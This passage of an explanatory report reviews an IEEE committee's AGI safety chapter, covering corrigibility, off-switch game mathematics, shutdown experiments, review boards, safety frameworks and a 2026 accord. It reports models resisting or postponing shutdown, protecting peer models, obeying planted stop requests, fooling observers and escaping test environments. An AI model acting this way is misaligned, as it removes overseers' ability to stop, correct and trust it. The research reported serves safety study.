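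Hostile inputs are still a serious problem. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that an agent reads. Sudden capability gain is harder to test for, because a team cannot easily cause an unexpected jump in a system's abilities and watch how it fails.

### What corrigible means

In the 2016 wording, the committee used different verbs for different goals, perhaps deliberately. Teams should "contribute to" safety research and "work to" achieve transparency, secure environments and graceful failure, but they should "ensure" corrigibility. That is a lot to ask, since the paper the committee cited for the definition of corrigibility, by Nate Soares and colleagues (2015), treated it as an unsolved problem.

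According to Thorstad's summary, Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would:

- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes

In its own, narrower summary, the committee asks for systems that operators can shut down and modify, and that help, or at least do not resist, when operators try. A system that always obeyed shutdown commands but lied about whether one was needed would fit this summary, although it would fail the original definition.

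Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it would allow shutdown and otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The committee also cited Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who studied how a robot that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions if operators keep interrupting it. They showed that certain learning methods can still find the best way to do the task, as if nobody had interfered, provided there are some limits on how often operators interrupt. These methods keep interruptions from distorting what the robot learns, but they do not give a robot that understands its off switch a reason to leave the switch alone.

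### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for such a reason in the robot's uncertainty about what people want. Their model builds on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework in the Berkeley paper that the committee cited in 2016. In this framework, a robot tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is.

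The robot is considering an action that has value *U* to the human. *U* may be positive or negative, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0 to both.

A rational human who knows *U* allows the action when *U* is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth whichever is larger, *U* or 0. Without the human's help, the robot has to choose on the basis of the average value of *U*. Writing E for the average over the robot's beliefs, the comparison is:

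E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better option the robot could choose on its own. The inequality holds because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, so its average cannot be less than E[*U*] or 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3:

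- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The extra 3 points come from the bad actions that the human stops. The robot aims to do what is good for the human, and the human's decision is evidence of what that is, so the robot has a reason to wait even if it does not care about obedience. A switch that went off at random would provide no such evidence, and the robot would have no reason to wait for it.

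People make mistakes, however. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, then deferring is worth:

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.3 × *e* × (−10) = 7 − 10*e*

This is greater than 4 only when *e* is below 0.3. At 0.3 the robot is indifferent, and above that it does better to bypass the human. The threshold equals the robot's chance of being wrong because a mistake is equally bad in either direction. A robot that was 99% sure of its action would defer only to someone who erred less than 1% of the time. That 99% estimate might also be badly wrong, which is when people would most want to stop the robot.

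Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a slightly more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to wait is:

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*, and *π*′ is the rate at which that probability rises with *U*. *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices closely follow the value of the action. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. When Δ is negative, the robot does not wait. The paper's example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows that it should drive there safely, and the toddler's decisions are weak evidence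 of whether it is doing so, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

### Objections to the game

Designers cannot simply make a robot very uncertain, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also noted that in their model the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

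Later researchers have questioned most of the other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of belief and human error, and criticises the original's distributions as typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lists several more objections. Carey examined the assumption that human and robot have exactly the same interests. Freedman and Gleave showed that the main results hold only if human feedback costs nothing, and also studied games with more than one round.

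The game's most important assumption for the AGI committee's concerns is that the robot shares the human's interests, so it already cares what the human wants. A robot that has learned the wrong goal may understand that the human wants to switch it off, but it has no reason to comply unless it cares what the human wants.

Garber and colleagues keep the shared interests and the rational human, and drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In their example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether its code is the old kind or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

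| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average result of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The person does better if the assistant asks only about modern code and runs old code, which is half of all cases, without asking. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

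An obvious remedy is for the human and the assistant to talk. If either can tell the other everything it knows, the other can safely make the whole decision. But when they can exchange only limited messages, communication sometimes makes the assistant defer less. Giving the human more information or the assistant less can also have this effect. These findings complicate oversight of advanced AI, which may well know more than its overseers. An AI that bypasses people for their own good looks much like one that does so for worse reasons, and people might lack the information to tell them apart.

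Another line of work changes the agent's preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who also co-wrote *ShutdownMod*, has proposed agents that have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, and aim only to do well in whatever time they have. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents on this principle to collect coins in a grid. Thorstad objects that such agents can miss out on large rewards. In his example, an agent can finish after two steps or press a button to get three more steps and reach more coins. An ordinary agent usually presses the button, but the trained agent chooses between the short and long games at random, even if the long one offers vastly more coins. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a "safety tax", and thinks researchers need better evidence about how often AI will resist shutdown before they can judge whether the loss is justified.

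### Whether language models accept shutdown

Developers do not build current language models around an explicit estimate of what a human values, so the mathematics does not establish how these models behave, and researchers have had to test them. The best-known experiments, published in 2025, come from the American group Palisade Research. According to Thorstad, thirteen models worked on a series of maths problems and were told partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

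Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and had not told them to allow shutdown. When the researchers added that instruction, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when the researchers told it to put shutdown above everything else.

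Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that unclear instructions explained these results, because the models had two orders, to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, with no indication of which took priority. Thorstad reports that the team eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them that shutdown took priority and how to comply with it. The models still always complied when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them. Every model also complied when the team moved the shutdown to after the task. If the models had a strong desire to survive, they should have resisted in at least one of these conditions.

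Palisade had found signs of the opposite. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models resisted shutdown more often when told they would never run again. The findings are compatible if the prospect of permanent shutdown affects a model mainly when its instructions leave some doubt. Palisade acknowledged that it lacked robust explanations for the behaviour.

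People who discussed the DeepMind reply online disagreed about how reassuring it was. Some thought a model that resists shutdown only to finish its assigned task was much safer than one with a lasting drive to survive, because clear instructions could override the task. Others answered that Omohundro's argument was always about resisting shutdown to achieve some other goal, and finishing maths problems is a goal. They also doubted that developers could write an explicit exception for every unwanted subgoal. The maths experiment cannot settle this, because it tests only one subgoal in one situation.

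Thorstad raises that limitation too, and adds that continuing the maths problems would not have harmed anyone. Biyani and colleagues have since tested a much wider range of situations. They inserted six kinds of shutdown request at ten points in each of 150 recorded tasks and ran every combination on seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recorded developer conversations.

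They also ran tests without the signature check, and planted unauthorised stop requests in files that the agents read. For the command-line tasks, the results were:

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
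| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 always stopped when it could verify the request and almost never obeyed a planted one, so its apparently strong resistance to shutdown in the middle column may just come from rejecting messages from unknown senders. Gemini's low figure without the signature check seems less impressive because it also obeyed 26 planted requests, and an attacker could use that readiness to stop to disable it. The planted requests were few and all used the same prompt, and the two main conditions differed in more than the signature check, so small differences between models mean little.

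Some agents continued after confirming that a request was genuine. Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because its finished work was "unsubmitted". Other failures were less worrying: in 18.5% of the labelled non-compliant responses in the developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but selected the command for postponing. The results support the DeepMind team's emphasis on clear instructions, but they also show that agents sometimes put an unfinished task ahead of a clear, authenticated request.

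A system might also interfere with the shutdown of other systems. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which AI models acted to protect one another. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human patterns of concern, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. The committee's definition of corrigibility covers only how a system responds when its own operators try to stop or change it.

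### Human feedback and side effects

Learning from human feedback was still an experimental technique when the committee added it in 2017. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then use its predictions as a reward. Christiano, a member of the committee in 2016, helped develop the method.

Human feedback teaches a system what people approve of, which may differ from what they would want if they knew more. Researchers noticed this weakness early. The robotic claw that fooled its human observers was trained this way. Garber and colleagues cite later work by Lang and colleagues showing that when people see only part of what a system does, this training can lead it to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

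The committee's last goal was to give systems built-in knowledge of side effects. A cleaning robot that knows what water does to electrical equipment can avoid a lot of damage without a separate rule for every appliance. Developers mostly did not build in such knowledge by hand, but language models acquired a lot of it from text. This has made them much better at foreseeing consequences, but Hacker-Opus's attacks showed that they do not reliably avoid harmful ones. A system must also give the damage it foresees enough weight against the task.

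### What became ordinary practice

Human feedback is the clearest success among the chapter's recommendations, since it is now a normal part of making an AI assistant. Large AI developers also routinely do safety research and run agents in restricted environments, though neither practice guarantees a safe result. They read models' written reasoning, but this gives them far less understanding than the committee wanted before a system was released. Progress on graceful failure is uneven, since systems have become better at handling unfamiliar situations but still have trouble with hostile inputs. General training has given models broad knowledge of consequences, but not the dependable restraint that this knowledge was meant to support.

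Researchers now measure corrigibility, and clear instructions and signed requests can improve it a great deal. But no developer can yet "ensure" it in the committee's sense. Even with a way to verify the request, none of the seven models Biyani and colleagues tested stopped every time across all their scenarios.

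## Review boards, openness and the common good

Besides setting technical goals, the AGI committee asked AI organisations to create review boards and protect staff who raise safety concerns. It asked researchers to share their safety work, to design systems that do not depend on their operators being good people, and to develop superintelligence only for everyone's benefit. These recommendations were voluntary, but some have since appeared in company policy and law, usually in a narrower form.

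### What a review board would do

The committee took the idea of a review board from medicine and social science, where a researcher who wants to run a drug trial, for instance, usually has to submit the plan to an ethics board first. In IEEE's 2016 draft, the committee gave two reasons why ambitious AI projects need similar boards. First, the ethical questions get harder as systems become more capable, and may come to include whether an AI system, or something it simulates, has moral weight of its own. Second, researchers' biases can make them too optimistic about their own work. The committee added that a board can protect a company from lawsuits and damage to its reputation. That may persuade a company to set one up, but a board that exists to protect the company may hesitate to put unfavorable findings in writing.

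Review board members should be impartial experts from a range of fields. They should consider as many safety and ethical issues as possible and work with the researchers continually from the start of a project. This follows from the committee's view that safety is hard to add late. A board that first sees a finished system can delay its release, but it cannot easily change how the team built it. For more on boards, the committee referred readers to Yampolskiy and Fox.

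The draft does not specify how much power a board should have, who should appoint its members, or what should happen if a company ignores it. Its boards would "support and oversee" researchers, which could mean anything from offering advice to stopping a project. University ethics boards in the United States can stop a project, because federally funded research on people generally cannot go ahead without their approval. Years later, Schuett, in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, still found only limited work on designing AI ethics boards, and none on how particular design choices could help reduce the risks from AI.

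### Events that trigger a special review

The committee wanted each project to decide in advance which events would call for a special review. Its examples were a system performing dramatically better than expected, improving itself rapidly, or failing to be corrigible, for instance by resisting shutdown. Agreeing on these warning signs early makes it harder for a team to explain them away just before a launch.

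Large AI developers now have written safety frameworks that work in a related way. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises to take extra precautions. These thresholds only partly match the committee's triggers.

The committee's rule would call in the board when a model performs above expectations. If a team predicted that its next model would score 40% on a biology test and it scored 75%, the rule would apply because the team had misjudged its own system, even if a score of 75% was harmless. A capability threshold would have no effect until the model could do something dangerous. But if the team correctly predicted that its model could help make a biological weapon, there would be no surprise to trigger the rule, and only the threshold would help. A careful developer would use both, and would have to write down its predictions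 before testing. Anthropic's policy in 2025 used growth as a trigger, calling for a full assessment after a roughly fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of improvements to an existing model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is much more specific about self-improvement than the draft. A model reaches the "critical" level if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The second test is easier to check than the word "rapid", but a model could meet it very late. After three months at five times the 2024 speed, the company would already have made fifteen months' worth of progress at the old rate.

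Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the committee's concern with corrigibility. The September 2025 version covers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. However, its thresholds concern whether a model reasons well enough to undermine human control, while the committee wanted a review when a system actually resisted. That trigger would need a minimum rate or severity to be practical. In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, every model failed to comply at least occasionally, so a board that met after each failure would have to meet constantly.

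California has put a version of this trigger into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came into force in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report certain critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring counts as an incident if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless researchers deliberately provoked the deception in a test. Reporting to a government office is more than the committee asked for, but the law does not require an independent board to review the project.

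### What happened to DeepMind's board

The 2016 draft names two organisations that already had review boards, Google DeepMind and Lucid AI. Lucid, a small company in Texas, had a six-person board whose membership was public and included an official from Unicef and a professor from Imperial College London. DeepMind was a far more important example because it was openly trying to build AGI, but outsiders knew almost nothing about its board.

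Efrati (2014) first reported, in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, that Google had agreed to create the board as part of buying DeepMind. According to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017), the promise mattered a great deal to DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who also served on one of IEEE's committees, said that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer was not the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the board.

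In January 2016, eleven months before the committee held the board up as an example, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told the newspaper that it had met and was "progressing very well". At that point it was mainly meant to teach its members about the issues. DeepMind would not say who they were or what they discussed. Bostrom defended the silence, arguing that a board for long-term questions should put quality before speed.

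Impartiality may also have been a problem. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a book about Hassabis, describes a gathering that Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended at Musk's company SpaceX. An online *Book review* that quotes the passage identifies the gathering as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. In Mallaby's telling, the two men used what they heard there about DeepMind's plans to help start a competitor, OpenAI. The account is sympathetic to Hassabis's side, but it shows why a board needs rules on conflicts of interest as well as expert members.

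The board may have had more legal power than the committee knew. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to an anonymous source, it gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology if the company ever created it. Another source told Hodson that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. A board with legal control of AGI would be much stronger than one that only gives advice. But founders are not impartial reviewers of their own company, and such a contract would also need a definition of AGI that both sides accepted.

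DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure for their research. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind, which describes internal safety councils on its website, one led by co-founder Shane Legg. Neither Google nor DeepMind has published a decision by the original board, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ever reviewed a project.

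Google's more public boards did not last either. Afifi-Sabet's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* reported that the company closed an external AI council in 2019, little more than a week after creating it. Google had faced criticism for its choice of members. The same month, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* described the end of a panel that had reviewed DeepMind's work with British hospitals since 2016. That panel came fairly close to the committee's idea. Its members were unpaid and free to speak publicly, and they included the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. But their independence offered little protection, because Google could still close the panel after taking over DeepMind's health business.

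### Boards and auditors since then

OpenAI has an arrangement that is harder to undo. A safety and security committee of its non-profit foundation can order the company to halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made this power a condition of allowing OpenAI to restructure in 2025. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not work for OpenAI. The committee is probably the closest thing at a large AI company to the board that the 2016 draft describes, although it oversees all of OpenAI's models and does not follow each project from inside.

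The US federal government has mostly encouraged companies to accept oversight voluntarily. Fifteen companies made safety commitments to President Biden's administration in 2023, and Apple joined them the next year, according to the White House (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release, PPC Land (2026) reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called it an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

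Trump then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the accord's wording to recent incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

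The two-page document, which Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports has the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and give an independent committee of its board of directors responsibility for the whole arrangement. Some of this resembles the 2016 advice:

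| The 2016 draft | The 2026 accord |
|---|---|
| A board of impartial experts from several fields | An independent committee of directors, plus an outside auditor |
| Review from the start of each project | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Special reviews after events agreed in advance | No such events |
| The widest possible range of safety and ethical issues | Capabilities and alignment, especially cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking |
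| Standards developed by the whole field | Regular meetings of the companies to set standards |

The auditor's job is limited to assessing whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a company decides to inspect one in every thousand tasks that its agents carry out, an auditor could truthfully report that the inspections work as intended, even if that is far too few. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor and no single testing method.

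Independence will vary between companies as well. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him. An outside evaluator may also depend on the company's goodwill. For example, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. In early October 2026 it was a week old, too recent to judge whether the companies were keeping to it.

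### Good outcomes without virtuous operators

A review board helps when researchers make poor decisions, but the committee also advised teams to pursue designs that lead to good outcomes "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". It reasoned that moral dilemmas often have no satisfactory answer, and that a team about to deploy a very capable system would face an enormous "moral hazard", the economic term for the temptation to take risks when somebody else will bear the consequences.

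A bank can require two employees to be present to open a vault, so that one dishonest employee cannot empty it. An AI company can similarly guard against a bad employee by requiring two people to approve changing a model's instructions or copying the model, though this does not prevent misconduct by the company itself.

The advice conflicts with corrigibility when applied to the company as a whole. A malicious operator who can modify a system can give it new goals, while one who can only shut it down can deprive people of its benefits. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted systems that would provably keep human-friendly values while repeatedly improving themselves. Such a system would be safer from a malicious operator, but nobody could easily correct a mistake its designers had made about those values.

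Someone also has to choose the values. Yudkowsky suggested leaving much of this work to the AI, which would estimate what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on that estimate. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, and Bostrom discusses it at length in *Superintelligence*. The designers would still have to decide whose wishes count, how to predict what those people would want under these conditions, and what to do when the predicted wishes conflict.

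Even a designer who only wants to follow the majority can end up deciding the result by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose three groups of equal size must choose between goals A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the designer holds a vote between A and B first, A wins and then loses to C. If the first vote is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A.

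Companies have tried to give outsiders a say in some of these choices. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The researchers still chose the participants and turned the results into text they could use for training. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, tells them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. This follows the spirit of the committee's advice, but Anthropic can rewrite the document and retrain the models. The draft partly allows for this problem by asking teams only to "minimize" their reliance on virtue.

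### Sharing research and raising concerns

The committee admired the openness of academic AI research and worried that commercial work would weaken it. It wanted researchers to discuss safety freely across companies and countries. It thought the case for openness in other research was "not quite so clear-cut" and told teams to weigh the risks of disclosure against the benefits.

Ethically Aligned Design cited a 2016 paper by Bostrom on the effects of openness. If every team can quickly copy the leader's latest results, the leader has only a small advantage. It may lose that advantage by stopping for a few months of safety work, so it has a reason not to stop. But openness also makes it harder for one group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom thought it desirable for a project to be open enough for outsiders to contribute to its safety work and examine its plans.

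In practice, safety research is hard to separate from other AI research. Training from human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research, but it helped turn language models into successful commercial products, which intensified the competition that worried Bostrom. The method would have fallen under both a rule to publish all safety research and a rule to withhold anything that makes AI more useful.

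Companies also have several reasons for secrecy, and outsiders often cannot tell which one applies. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies, although it had just added 150 organisations. Hodson found DeepMind researchers who complained of needing layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper. The company reportedly wanted to avoid frightening the public about AGI. This is nearly the opposite of what the committee wanted, since a frightening result may be the one other researchers most need to see.

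To protect openness, the committee also recommended that institutions encourage researchers to tell "the wider AI research community", without fear of retribution, if their laboratory was not following the best safety practices in the world. OpenAI did nearly the opposite for some years, making departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Press reports in May 2024 led it to drop the practice. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks.

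SB 53 gives some of these people legal protection, but less than the committee proposed. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the state attorney general, the federal government, or a suitable person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

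If a safety engineer's team skipped a shutdown test that every other laboratory runs, the committee's proposal would let her tell the whole field. SB 53 would not protect her if she posted about it online. It would protect a report to the attorney general if she reasonably believed the omission created a catastrophic danger, or if her company had promised the test in its published safety framework, because large developers must follow their own frameworks. A colleague who worked on billing software and noticed the same omission would have to rely on other employment laws. A protected report might do more good than an online post, since the attorney general can sue a company and other researchers cannot. But those researchers would not learn about the problem, and informing them was part of the committee's purpose.

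### The common good principle

The chapter ends with Bostrom's common good principle, from his book *Superintelligence*. Under this principle, people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all humanity", and it should serve "widely shared ethical ideals". The committee encouraged developers to adopt the principle as a moral norm.

A similar rule became the last of the 23 Asilomar principles in January 2017, a month after the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*. Mallah's organisation, FLI, held the conference in California that produced them. Principle 23 adds that the benefit should not go to just "one state or organization". The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. According to The New York Times (2018), those present included Hassabis, Musk, Bostrom and Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory. A rule that nearly all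 the heads of competing laboratories can accept probably does not require any of them to change much.

The principle would rule out a government openly building superintelligence to dominate other countries, or a company openly building it solely to enrich its owners, but few developers would describe their plans that way. Suppose one company releases its most capable model for anyone to download, so that no single organisation controls the technology, while another keeps its model private because criminals might misuse it. Both can sincerely claim to be acting for all humanity, and the principle gives no way to choose between them. It also sets no threshold for when a system is close enough to superintelligence for the rule to apply. Even the accord's stated aim of a "positive future for the American people and the world" would fit the principle, although the aim mentions one country first.

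Bostrom suggested that a company could make the principle more definite by adopting a "windfall clause". Its shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high limit, such as a trillion dollars a year, and humanity as a whole would receive the rest. If the company made $1.2 trillion, it would owe $200 billion, or about $25 for each of eight billion people. Anyone could check whether it had paid. But the clause would not cover how carefully the company should test its model or who should control it.

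OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help. As a typical trigger, the charter suggests a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. Keeping this promise would be a major sacrifice, and it commits OpenAI to a specific action in a recognisable situation. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve its help.

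## How the chapter changed between the 2016 and 2017 drafts

The AGI committee kept its main arguments and most of its advice in the 2017 draft. It lengthened the chapter from seven pages to ten, explained terms it had previously taken for granted, and reworded several claims. The main differences are:

| Subject | 2016 draft | 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Key terms | AGI is another name for "future highly capable AI systems"; for superintelligence, a pointer to Bostrom | Definitions of intelligence, AGI and superintelligence |
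| When AGI might arrive | No estimate | A survey of AI researchers |
| Human-like minds | No warning | A warning against assuming that AGI will have one |
| Alignment | Some systems are much harder to align than others | Some AGI designs probably cannot be aligned |
| Adding safety late | "Retrofitting" may be difficult | Harder "later in the design lifecycle" |
| Technical goals | Five, inside the candidate recommendations | Seven, in the background |
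| Case for review boards | Includes protection from lawsuits and bad publicity | Outside scrutiny of the research |
| Examples of review boards | Google DeepMind and Lucid AI | Lucid AI dropped |
| Support for the common good norm | Bostrom's principle | The Asilomar principles as well |

### Definitions, dates and human-like minds

Readers of the 2016 draft could not easily tell which systems the chapter covered. For example, a program that beats every human at the board game Go is highly capable but cannot book a train ticket. In 2017 the committee began with a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They had collected about seventy definitions and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Go program does poorly by this measure because it can act in only one environment.

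This definition concerns how well a system achieves its goals, whatever they are, so a system does not need feelings, consciousness or goals of its own choosing to count as intelligent. The committee's definition of AGI is less exact, because "comparably to humans" does not specify which humans or which tasks. For example, a system that outdoes most professors at mathematics but loses track of a simple office job is hard to classify.

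The committee also cited a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), as evidence that most experts expected AI to surpass human-level intelligence this century. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 and asked when machines, without help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of those contacted, 352 replied. The combined forecast was a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061.

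In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The combined forecast was much later, with a 50% chance after 122 years, or by about 2138, even though the two questions seem close to equivalent, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The committee's "this century" therefore fits the forecast for tasks but not the one for occupations. About four in five of the researchers did not reply, and experts in machine learning are not necessarily good at forecasting it. Still, the survey was an improvement on the 2016 chapter, which offered no evidence.

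In the third addition to the introduction, the committee warned against people's tendency to picture a very intelligent machine as a very intelligent person. It argued that human brains are one of many possible kinds of mind, and that AGI need not resemble them any more than an aeroplane resembles a bird. It concluded that compassion, morality and common sense will not automatically come with intelligence.

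Large language models have since complicated this warning. They do not work like brains, but they have learned a good deal of common sense and many human patterns of behaviour from enormous amounts of human writing. It can be a serious mistake to assume either that a model will share human motives or that its behaviour will be entirely alien.

### From difficult to impossible

The committee strengthened one of its technical claims. In the 2016 draft, it wrote that AI systems would probably "vary widely in how difficult they are to align". Neglecting this could leave a team with a lot of technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but take extra work to fix later. A team can usually fix them, even if doing so takes a lot of work.

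In 2017 the committee wrote that some AGI architectures probably cannot be aligned with human interests. An architecture is a system's main parts and how they work together. If an architecture is hard to align, a company can hire more safety researchers or delay its launch, but if alignment is impossible, the company has to abandon the design, perhaps after spending billions of dollars on it.

The claim is plausible but hard to test. When a team fails to align a system, the cause may be the architecture, the training, or the lack of a method that nobody has discovered yet. Proving that an architecture can't be aligned would require exact definitions of the architecture and of human interests, and there is no agreed definition of human interests. The claim is most useful as a reason to compare several designs before a company depends on one of them.

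The committee's other main technical claim became more ordinary. The 2016 draft's word "retrofitting" suggests adding safety to a finished system. The 2017 version says that designing for safety may be much harder "later in the design lifecycle" than earlier. The 2016 wording applies mainly to a company that tries to add safety near the end. The 2017 wording applies at every stage, from choosing a design to training a model, training it further to behave well, and releasing it, because each step makes some earlier choices harder to undo.

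Engineers in most fields would accept this without an argument about superintelligence. Moving a wall is much easier on a drawing than in a finished building. The new wording is also easier to defend against the objection that developers add much of a model's good behaviour after its initial training, because late changes can work and still do less than earlier ones would have.

### The goals leave the recommendations

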